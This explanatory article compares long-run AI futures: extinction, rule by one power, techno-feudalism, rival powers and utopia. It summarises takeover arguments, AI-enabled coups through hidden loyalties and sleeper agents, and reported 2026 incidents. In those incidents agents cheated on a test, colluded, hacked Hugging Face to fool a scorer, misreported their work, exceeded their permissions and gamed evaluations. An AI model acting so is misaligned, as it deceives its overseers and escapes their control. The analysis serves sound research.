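# Long-run AI scenarios compared: utopia, extinction, rule by one power, many rival powers and techno-feudalism

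## The scenario families and how they are told apart

Long-run AI scenarios describe how the world might settle once artificial intelligence has matched and then far exceeded human ability. Philosophers, computer scientists, forecasters and think tanks have been writing them for more than twenty years. Some are forecasts, some are exercises for testing policy, and a few openly describe the future their writers want. One online list, *60+ Possible Futures*, ranges from a treaty that caps computing power to an AI that proclaims itself the Messiah, but most of the scenarios people seriously argue about fit into five families: humanity dies out or loses control; one person, company or state rules; a few owners live off AI while the majority depends on them; many powers compete with nobody in charge; and nearly everyone lives very well.

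A few terms recur in all the scenarios. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is close to the definition in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's (2025) paper on AI and national security. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that some experts reserve the term for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. That is a much higher bar, since a system that can outthink any single person might still be outmatched by everyone together. An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that feeds on itself because AI does the research that improves AI. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Solving alignment rules out some bad futures but not others, because an aligned AI can still serve someone with terrible aims.

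### The five families

The darkest family covers extinction and disempowerment, which is the permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, an AI waits until it has enough robots and then releases a bioweapon. In slower versions, people in firms, ministries and armies hand one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. Amadori and colleagues group these slower endings with extinction because the loss is about as large and as final.

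In the rule-by-one-power family, AI obeys its controllers, and the danger lies in who they are. The central concept is the singleton, a world order with one highest decision-maker that can prevent any challenge to itself, whether that is a state, a person, an AI or a world government. The usual route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of company leaders and government officials controls an aligned superintelligence and, through it, the fate of humanity. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) studies a narrow version in which fewer than 25 people control the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone has solved alignment. An estimate made on such assumptions is a conditional probability, the chance of the outcome if the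 assumptions hold. It is of little use for judging the overall chance without an estimate of how likely the assumptions are.

In a techno-feudal outcome, a few owners of AI and capital take most income, and the majority depends on their favour or on transfers. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, describes a scenario called Permanent Underclass, in which AI automates almost all jobs and wages disappear, leaving only income from capital or welfare. A person's place in life then depends on how much capital they had when wages disappeared. Borretti allows for material abundance, so nobody need go hungry, but the scenario is still feudal because most people are dependent. *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay by Dean from OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, makes a political argument that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse, whereas a state with autonomous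 weapons and revenue from data centres might not need their consent. This worry applies as much to a single ruler as to an owning class.

In the fourth family, called multipolar, several powers, human or artificial, hold advanced AI and none can overrule the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a version in which states deter one another much as nuclear powers do. Any state that tries to become the sole dominant power can expect its rivals to sabotage its AI projects before it succeeds. The powers can also be companies. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company has two competitors one month behind it.

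The last family is the future that is very good for nearly everyone. Writers agree that it brings abundance, but on little else. *Five Worlds of AI* (Aaronson and Barak, 2023) describes Singularia, a world whose AIs act towards people as benevolent gods. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (July 2026) proposes, rather than forecasts, a nearly opposite future in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, researchers publish all their AI work, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

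All five families assume that AI becomes powerful enough to reorganise society. In the main alternative, which Aaronson and Barak call AI-Fizzle, it does not. Borretti describes a milder version, Enduring Complementarity, in which AI's abilities stay uneven and most people keep working alongside it.

### Good or bad, one or many

Discussions of these futures often confuse "bimodal" with "multipolar". "Bimodal" describes a forecast that puts most of the probability on two kinds of outcome, here very good and very bad, and little on anything between them. "Multipolar" describes a world with several powers.

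The number of powers in a forecast does not determine whether it is bimodal, with its probability split between very good and very bad outcomes. Someone might be certain that a single AI will rule, and give half the probability to an AI that looks after people and half to one that kills them. That forecast is bimodal but includes no multipolar world. Someone else might be certain of a multipolar world and expect it to be roughly as good and as bad as the present one. A forecast can also name two outcomes without being bimodal, if both are very bad. The AI Futures Project summarised *AI 2027* as predicting either extinction or irreversible concentration of power, and the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the default path leads to the end of the world or to permanent techno-oligarchy. Most people would count both outcomes in each forecast as very bad, which puts all the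 probability at one end.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term singleton, distinguishes how many powers rule from how well they rule. "Singletons could be good, bad, or neutral," he wrote in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both be singletons. The argument for a good singleton is that it could end problems that independent powers may be unable to solve among themselves, such as arms races or a scramble for resources in space. The argument against singletons is that a bad one has no neighbours to correct it. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life could be better.

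Multipolar worlds divide in the same way. *60+ Possible Futures* describes two in which many AIs compete for resources and sometimes cooperate. They differ only in whether some of the AIs care about people. If none do, the AIs ignore humans until too little is left for humans to live on. If some do, people survive for as long as those AIs hold the balance of power.

The number of powers matters for policy because two people could agree on how good or bad the future is likely to be and still want opposite things from their governments. According to *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, a country that wants a world with one power needs secrecy, speed and heavy military research, while a stable world of several powers needs verification, openness and trust between nuclear states.

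### Five questions that sort the families

The first distinction is whether anyone builds superintelligence. Extinction scenarios usually require it, but techno-feudal ones can happen without it. In Borretti's scenario, the underclass appears once ordinary AI can do almost every job.

The scenarios also differ in whether people keep control of AI, and in how many people do. If a committee of ten keeps control, everyone else may have lost about as much say over the future as if an AI had taken control.

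Scenarios also differ in how many people or groups hold power, and in some of them nobody does. Borretti distinguishes intent alignment, where an AI takes only actions its operator would approve of, from value alignment, where it follows an impersonal system of values. An intent-aligned AI is controlled by its operator, but a value-aligned AI that becomes dominant is not controlled by anyone.

Scenarios with similar labour markets can differ greatly depending on who receives the gains from AI. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discusses a stage of *Plan A*, around 2036, when only 8% of Americans still have jobs. The labour market is nearly the same in the Permanent Underclass scenario, but in *Plan A* a citizens' dividend replaces lost wages and many companies in many countries offer equivalent AI.

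The last question is whether anyone can undo the result. Lock-in is a state of affairs that lasts for a very long time because nothing inside it can change it. Bostrom thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might be stable forever. Borretti is less sure, at least for an AI ruler, because its values might drift over millions or billions of years of self-modification, though that would be too late to help anyone alive at the start. Kokotajlo makes reversibility a founding principle of *Plan A*. If the agreement between the United States and China collapses, the data centres built since it was signed are to be destroyed, so that a new race would start from roughly where things stood at the signing.

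The table gives the typical answers for each family, followed by three named scenarios.

| Family or scenario | Does anyone build superintelligence? | Do people keep control? | Who holds the technology? | Who receives the gains? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Usually | No | No human | The AI, or nobody | No |
| Rule by one power | Usually | A few do, or an AI rules | One power | Whomever the ruler favours | Probably not |
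| Techno-feudal | Not necessarily | The owners do | A few owners | Owners first, others through transfers | Perhaps, while the majority has political power |
| Many powers | Usually | Varies by holder | Several or many | Depends on bargaining and force | In part, as power shifts |
| Very good future | Either | Yes, or a benevolent AI rules | One, several or many | Nearly everyone | Depends on the design |
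| *AI 2027*, race ending | Yes | No | No human | The AI | No |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Yes | A committee does | One committee | Whomever the committee favours | No |
| *Plan A* | Yes, in 2040 | Yes, if alignment succeeds | Dozens of companies in many countries | Citizens, through a dividend | By design, during the slow decade |

The families overlap because some describe who holds the technology (rule by one power and the multipolar world) and others describe who gains from it (the techno-feudal outcome and the very good one). A kindly world government is both rule by one power and a very good outcome, and *Plan A* is both multipolar and very good. A world of three rival companies, each with its own dependent population, would be both multipolar and techno-feudal.

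### How earlier writers divided the field

Bostrom divides scenarios mainly by whether the world has a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which he calls a singleton. A singleton can contain many different independent agents, as a liberal democracy does, and it could even be a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. By this definition, a treaty strong enough to stop every possible defector would come close to being a singleton. The deal in *Plan A* falls short because each country regulates its own companies and the deal can break down.

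The physicist Max Tegmark shifted the emphasis from how many rule to who rules. His *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked readers whether they wanted superintelligence and who should be in control if it arrived. The twelve scenarios in his book *Life 3.0*, summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), are mostly answers to these two questions. In Enslaved God, humans confine the AI. In Benevolent Dictator, the AI runs society, and in Zookeeper, it keeps some people around, who lament their fate. The last two have the same power structure and differ almost entirely in what life is like for people. In the scenario called 1984, a human surveillance state permanently blocks progress towards superintelligence, so lasting rule by one power does not require superintelligence, although most recent writing on the subject assumes superintelligence is involved.

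*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) classifies scenarios by the path civilization takes over its whole future: roughly level (status quo), downward (catastrophe), or upward through radical technology or expansion into space. The classes can overlap, since a technological breakthrough might lead to either catastrophe or expansion. Who holds control hardly enters into the scheme. Its illustrative curves plot an unspecified measure of civilization's total size, so a world empire and a world of free republics could have the same curve. The paper acknowledges that plots of inequality might look different, and that someone whose ethics centre on the worst-off would want to see them. This matters a great deal for techno-feudal outcomes, because total wealth could soar while most people lost their independence.

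Aaronson and Barak sort scenarios first by the size of the change and then by whether it turns out well. If AI does not fizzle, it may bring a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, which goes well in Futurama and badly in AI-Dystopia. Or it may produce something like a new species, which is kind to humans in Singularia and kills them in Paperclipalypse. A commenter on the post, matt, attributed the disagreements between two camps in AI to one arguing about the first pair of scenarios and the other about the second. Aaronson and Barak also concede that the same future might be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, much as people now disagree about modern capitalism. This is a problem for any scheme that sorts scenarios into good and bad, including the five families.

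Amadori and colleagues classify beliefs about AI rather than future worlds. They group these beliefs by how transformative AI will be and whether people can keep control of it. Believers in the dominance and extinction doctrines both expect overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence soon, but they disagree about whether its operators can control it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many or most human tasks but leaves the economy and the balance of power recognisable. This doctrine covers techno-feudal outcomes as well as some very good ones. The scheme has no separate doctrine for a lasting balance among several superintelligent powers.

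Borretti's decision tree, from November 2026, comes nearest to the five questions, because Borretti asks several of them in order. The main fork is whether superintelligence arrives. If it does, Borretti asks whether alignment succeeds and of what kind, and then, only for AI that obeys an operator, how many such AIs there are. One gives a World State, a few give Power Concentration, and many give MAD World. Borretti uses the label Singleton only for the value-aligned AI, although Bostrom's definition would also include the World State. Because Borretti asks about full automation only on the branch without superintelligence, the Permanent Underclass appears only there, even though a few owners of obedient superintelligences could produce one just as easily. None of the ten endings is simply a good world for nearly everyone. Where one power rules, Borretti makes that depend on the operator's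 character or the AI's values.

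## Extinction or loss of human control

The best-known case for extinction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. The book argues that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with something like today's methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die. Bensinger and colleagues, setting out MIRI's position, expect the same result whether the builder is a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship, because the superintelligence would be in control, not whoever built it.

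Most of the argument for this view depends on the claim that no human controls the technology. Believers in the dominance doctrine described by Amadori and colleagues assume that operators can steer a superintelligence, in which case the danger comes from the operators. If operators cannot steer it, the winner of a race to superintelligence dies along with the losers.

### From training to extinction

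Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI models. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, and an algorithm adjusts those numbers for months until the model does well in training. The engineers choose the algorithm and the data, but nobody can predict the model's behaviour by looking at the finished numbers. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a critical review by Kraus (2025), their book compares engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

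Training for success also produces something like wanting, in a sense that implies no feelings. The chess program Stockfish "wants" to win in that it protects its queen, sets traps and changes its plan when an opponent interferes. Bensinger and colleagues think that solving long problems and pursuing goals are essentially the same thing, because a system that finishes a long project in a world full of surprises has to keep finding ways round obstacles. Someone who tries to switch the system off or change its goal is another obstacle. This is true even if the AI has no survival instinct, because it is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it is still running.

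The next difficulty is controlling which goals the AI ends up with. Researchers distinguish choosing a safe goal from getting any chosen goal into the system, and MIRI regards the second problem as more basic. Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured passing on genes and produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat, which served that end until people invented junk food. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly acquire a goal that matches helpfulness in training but departs from it later.

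Kraus objects that engineers can pause AI training, look at how it is going and write clever tests, while evolution had no engineers. This difference makes the analogy much weaker as a prediction. But engineers mostly test behaviour. In the standard method, human raters score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method therefore depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which they will not always be able to do when a plan is too complicated for them to follow.

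Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what a superintelligence would aim at, but they argue that more energy, more matter and fewer rivals would help it achieve nearly any aim. People live on sunlight, air and farmland that an AI could put to other uses. They could also build a second superintelligence with different aims, which gives the first one a reason to stop them. Even an AI that people could not threaten might kill them as a side effect. Bensinger and colleagues suggest that the heat and waste from self-replicating machinery could make Earth uninhabitable within months. They add that not knowing the AI's exact aim does not make the odds even, just as a lottery ticket does not have a 50% chance of winning merely because it must either win or lose.

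The argument also depends on the AI winning. As a lower bound on the AI's abilities, Bensinger and colleagues imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, completing about two hundred years of thought each week. They concede that experiments would slow the scientists down, but expect them to rely on simulation and on tiny machines or engineered microbes, which could be tested quickly.

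Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's fictional example, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security might have stopped it at each stage. Cheap AI monitors could read whatever a suspect model writes. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on the human side. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on the human side, and that the agents might collude. This answer again assumes that alignment is very hard, so it adds little independent support. If alignment is only moderately hard, a rogue AI is less likely to appear and more likely to meet opposition.

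AI Impacts, a research group, thinks that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like the present one would probably doom itself as well. People still run the power stations and chip factories. An AI would first need machines to replace them, which is why the robots matter in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The need for robots gives people more time to notice the danger, although people may well build the robots themselves because they are useful.

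### One attempt

Engineers usually get complicated things to work by letting them fail and then fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method stops working once AI is able to kill everyone if it preferred to. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book, divides AI development at that point. All safe testing happens before it, and the results have to hold after it. Their example is deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of your country. You could first make him pretend dictator of a town, but good behaviour there would be weak evidence of how he would rule the country, because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out.

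Researchers could test a weaker AI by trying to trick it into believing that it had a chance to seize power. But according to the supplement, an AI foolish enough to fall for this differs from one that can recognise a real chance. Scientific theories can similarly pass tests under some conditions and fail under others. Newton's physics passed almost every test for two centuries, and the main hints that it would fail at very high speeds were small oddities, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

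The obvious objection is that progress may be gradual enough for people to correct mistakes as they go. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sudden jump from AIs weak enough to study to AIs strong enough to win. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on one have a good chance of working on the next. Some generation must still be the first that could win, but gradual progress would make it much more like the ones people have already tested. The main dispute in this part of the argument is over how different that generation would be, and neither side has a way to measure this.

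Slow adoption might also give people more time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* says that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, AI methods come into use decades after their invention. It gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The example supports caution about adoption, but it also illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that a system can pass its tests and then fail in new conditions. Slow adoption by hospitals also does little to protect people from an AI that escapes from the company developing it.

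Another hope is that AI can help solve alignment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith favours a very serious effort to use AI labour this way. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help researchers see what goes on inside a model, but point out that seeing a fault does not repair it. They argue that an AI able to invent a working method on its own would already be too capable to trust, and that people cannot tell right proposals from wrong ones. Kraus doubts that these arguments rule out a middle range of AIs, capable enough to have useful ideas and safe enough not to kill anyone.

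That middle range seems to offer the most promising reply to the book. Alignment research includes plenty of work that people can check, such as finding bugs or testing whether an explanation of its behaviour predicts what a model does next. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case on questions where nobody can run the decisive test, such as what a much smarter system would do with a real chance at power.

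### Dead or only powerless

An AI could take all power from humans and still leave them alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what would happen if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He guesses that, in that case, the expected death toll would be about half of the people alive, and the chance of extinction, meaning that no human is left within 300 years, would be about 25%.

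Greenblatt agrees with MIRI that AIs with all the power and no reason to spare people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, which would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as software copies of their brains might reduce the loss to a trillionth. Even a very faint preference for human survival could therefore be enough for the AIs to spare people.

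Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least such a faint preference, and about 20% likely that the preference would make no difference. The AIs might be impatient, or competing so fiercely with one another that none would accept the delay. They might also never act on the preference, as people and organisations often fail to act on tiny priorities. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a faint preference exists and makes a difference. After allowing for AIs that care more strongly and AIs that do not want to expand quickly, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction through industrial growth at 15%. Most of the remaining risk comes from AIs that kill people to win or keep power, and a little from AIs that actively want people dead.

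The 85% is the number most open to dispute. One possible source of a faint preference is training on human data. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* includes the argument that people care a little about what cows want, although cows are powerless, and would not kill them for a trivial reason. The comparison is slightly worrying, since people kill a great many cows for fairly minor reasons. Greenblatt's other possible source is trade, because aliens whom the AI meets later might reward it for having kept humans alive. The trade might even be "acausal", meaning that parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

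A commenter on Greenblatt's post accepts the outline of the argument but puts the total chance that an AI would spare people after a takeover at 10 to 15% at most. The commenter attributes only 1% to preferences left over from training, reasoning that developers skilled enough to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. Another 1% comes from trade with branches of quantum reality where people solved alignment, and 5 to 10% from dealings with aliens. If these estimates are right, Greenblatt's own reasoning implies that a takeover would usually lead to extinction. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* is nearer to Greenblatt, and puts the chance that a takeover kills billions closer to 50% than to 99%.

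Some people also hope that ordinary trade would protect humans. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything, but it assumes that the weaker party continues to exist. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that nothing in the law guarantees that people could make more out of a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence could. Bensinger and colleagues add that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. These points answer the claim that people would produce enough to justify the resources they use, but not Greenblatt's argument, in which the AI chooses to use a small share of its resources to keep people alive.

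Yudkowsky and Soares answer that argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement. They argue that behaving nicely 95% of the time does not make an AI 95% nice, and that a slightly wrong preference about people could be worse than none. The AI might edit people to suit it better, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes. They think an AI that kept people as historical relics would be horrible too.

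This disagreement is partly about what counts as death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires them against their will into someone very different, so the edited humans are fatalities on both accounts. People held to the values of the 2020s would be alive but powerless. Yudkowsky and Soares consider even a comfortable human enclave a tragedy if the AI keeps the rest of the universe, and Greenblatt also expects a much worse future after any takeover. Greenblatt thinks the exact death toll should change few decisions today. That seems right for anyone deciding whether to prevent a takeover, though the toll would matter a great deal to people alive at the time.

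### When people do the killing

In the scenarios described so far, the AI kills for its own ends. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI. The classes cover every case, and a case that fits more than one goes in the first that applies. Killing counts as intentional even if the killers meant only some people to die.

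Critch and Tsimerman write a story for each class. In the story about states, governments program their red lines into fleets of AI-commanded drones, partly to look tough in negotiations. A small border violation sets off an automatic response, which crosses a more serious line on the other side, and the leaders find it hard to back down. In the story about institutions, robotics companies with their own fleets end up at war with their governments. One company develops a vaccine for its staff and then releases a pathogen, hoping to bargain with the vaccine, but the bargaining fails. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse an attack in realistic simulations until they have removed the flaws in their plan.

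The story in which nobody intends to kill is much slower. Robots gain legal rights and become the main producers, consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. This is an extreme version of gradual disempowerment, the piecemeal loss of human influence over the economy and politics. People who survive a loss of power may also die out later. In the last story, two AIs take over the world and keep the survivors entertained while building an economy that does not need them, then use them as raw material.

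These stories come with no probabilities, and several need a long run of bad luck. They are useful for showing how much an argument about misaligned AI leaves out. A perfectly obedient AI would not decide to kill people on its own, but it would also be more useful to a terrorist. An AI that refuses orders to kill would protect against the terrorist, but its makers would have to trust its judgement about when to refuse. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no solutions, because any way of preventing omnicide means giving somebody the power to prevent it, and who should have that power is a political question.

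### How AI systems behaved in 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, according to beSpacific's copy of METR's introduction (2026). They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from one week, which included the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board, at first to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack. The reason that appeared most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they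 could fool it.

This fits the first half of the MIRI argument fairly well. OpenAI did not want agents that would break into another company for a test score, but training produced them anyway. The investigators called the main model involved, an internal one, "highly persistent", a quality that Bensinger and colleagues expect to be both useful and dangerous. There is much less support for the second half. The agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and they did not aim to take over anything much larger than the test. A discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong quotes one agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded how well its safeguards had worked, so we cannot tell from the investigation how close the company came to losing control.

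The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before the July attack. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

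In September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deception than in the previous model, and that in some of them Astra did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less inclined to give up when a task was hard (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). The MIRI argument would lead one to expect both this persistence and the unauthorised actions.

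OpenAI has also tightened its safeguards. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company isolates GPT-6 Astra and similar models more strictly, monitors everything they do, including their written reasoning, and puts them through an alignment evaluation that can block their internal use. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model break its rules, much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This resistance is encouraging with regard to misuse, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do unprompted.

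Good scores are also becoming harder to interpret. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise them. A low cheating rate might mean that a model is honest or that it recognises the test. Even a score free of this problem would come from AIs with no realistic chance of taking over the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that what matters is how AIs behave when they have that chance. Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour because it shows that a method has already failed at an easier task, but it does not show that the method will fail in a way that kills everyone.

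The year's events also bear on correction. In the book, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the end of its training, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Kraus found that combination implausible. The leading AI companies of 2026 seem quite different from Sable's makers. They test their models, outsiders investigate some of the failures, and, according to the journalist Deepa Seetharaman, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after the July attack.

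These corrections were voluntary, though, and they followed failures that people could survive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some work again in August over its next model's hacking abilities, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. Bensinger and colleagues had warned that when a cautious developer stops, its rivals can carry on. They therefore want governments to build an international "off switch", with the monitoring and legal powers to shut down advanced AI projects everywhere.

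## Rule by one person, company or state

An AI able to overthrow every government for its own ends could also do so on someone's orders. If researchers solve alignment, that power goes to the AI's operators, and everyone else may be no better protected than before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) therefore lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself.

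*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has two endings. Both follow OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI does more and more of its research. In the race ending, the AI is misaligned, kills everyone and sends self-copying probes into space. In the slowdown ending, the US government merges the leading AI projects into OpenBrain and brings in outside researchers. The combined team switches to a design that keeps the AI's written reasoning readable, which lets them catch misalignment as it appears. They eventually build a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and senior officials. The committee happens to be generous and the world grows rich, but people outside it could have done little if it had been cruel.

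AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes the committee's extreme power as a less than desirable part of the story. The chief executive shares power only because the government partly nationalised AI before it was too late, and the paper describes it as all too plausible that a real chief executive would get further.

### Taking power without followers

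Dean's point that rulers have always needed people who could refuse them also applies to coups. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI removes this need, so one person or a small group could seize power even in an established democracy. The paper assumes very large numbers of AI copies that surpass top experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can do a soldier's job. If AI matched the human brain's computing efficiency by 2030, one project might run one to ten billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person.

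The simplest way to use this workforce is to replace people with AI that obeys the leader. Two of the paper's stories show how developers could build such AI without anyone plotting a coup at the time. In the first, a country in a tense rivalry hurriedly buys robot soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots will follow an illegal order in some situations. In the second, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction because managers think stricter ethical limits would slow the work. The AI will then also obey an instruction to give the next model a hidden loyalty.

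Hidden loyalties in AI systems could give someone an army they have no right to command. A chief executive who had replaced most staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into the next, until a government bought military robots that passed every test and later turned on it. Researchers have already built small demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide an aim until they can act on it. The plan works only if the builders are better at hiding loyalties than the buyers are at finding them. Forethought expects detection to be hardest when one company is far ahead of the bodies that oversee it.

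Sole access to the best AI might be enough to seize power even if no army or ministry had adopted it. A few executives or officials could keep the strongest model to themselves, giving security as the reason, and use it to design weapons or hack military robots already in service. They could also use it to produce propaganda and find loopholes in a constitution. They would not have to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

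All this is easiest to imagine if alignment is solved, but plotters might also rely on an AI that only pretends to be loyal. Their coup would succeed for a while, and then the AI would take power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* adds that even attempting a coup would help a misaligned AI, because the plotters have to trust it with the seizure of power and cannot easily bring in other people to watch it. People who expect alignment to fail therefore still have a reason to worry about human coups.

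### Who might do it

In November 2026, Stefan Torges, who posts online as nonplus, estimated how likely each kind of leader is to end up in charge. Torges assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. A group of fewer than 25 people counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilization and nobody can remove it. The group still counts if it sets the goals of the AIs that run things and then steps back. Torges leaves out worlds in which power gradually becomes concentrated among a few people without anyone trying to seize it.

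Torges gave each route a probability range and added up the midpoints, for a total of about 23%. The ranges came partly from gut feeling and partly from a simple model that takes more detailed gut feelings as inputs. Adding the midpoints is reasonable because only one group can end up in final control, so two routes cannot both succeed.

The leader of an autocracy already has few checks on their power and firm control of the army, and can easily take charge of AI developed at home. But autocracies are behind in most aspects of AI. They could try to catch up by stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), sabotaging rivals, trying a different technical approach, putting AI to use faster or investing on a huge scale. Democracies could respond with export controls, better security and cyberattacks. Torges gives this route 2–10% and considers it one of the two most likely.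 It becomes more plausible if superintelligence takes a long time, because an autocracy's high savings rates and light regulation would have longer to make a difference. An autocracy that got ahead might not need a war, because it could defend itself and outgrow everyone else.

An elected head of government may already have access to the best AI companies, but courts, legislatures and officers can resist a power grab. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential orders first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but this has little effect because the president was already replacing them, and the courts allow the change. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo says a president cannot become dictator by threatening to use nuclear weapons on cities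 that vote the wrong way, whereas superintelligence would be useful in domestic power struggles as well as foreign ones.

Routes led by a company alone add up to only about 8%. A company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. An alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company avoids much of this difficulty, and Torges ranks this route and the autocratic one as the two largest. The politician would have legal authority and armed forces, and the company would have the AI. Torges also considers a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states to share control of the future, a possibility that earlier work on AI-enabled coups had not covered. The limit of 25 people applies to all the partners in a coalition combined.

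If the company routes make up 8 of the 23 points, the other 15 or so involve a head of government. The scenario in which an autocrat overtakes the democracies accounts for about 6 of those, at the midpoint of the range.

Nearly all the routes also depend on some country gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because controlling one country is not enough to control the world. Torges separately estimates the chance of this at about 70%. Whether a technical lead would be that decisive is highly disputed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists, as one possible result of building human-level AI, that not much happens because progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. Lowering the 70% to 35% would roughly halve most of Torges's estimates. The estimate for a deal between leaders would not change, because such a deal does not require one country to beat the others.

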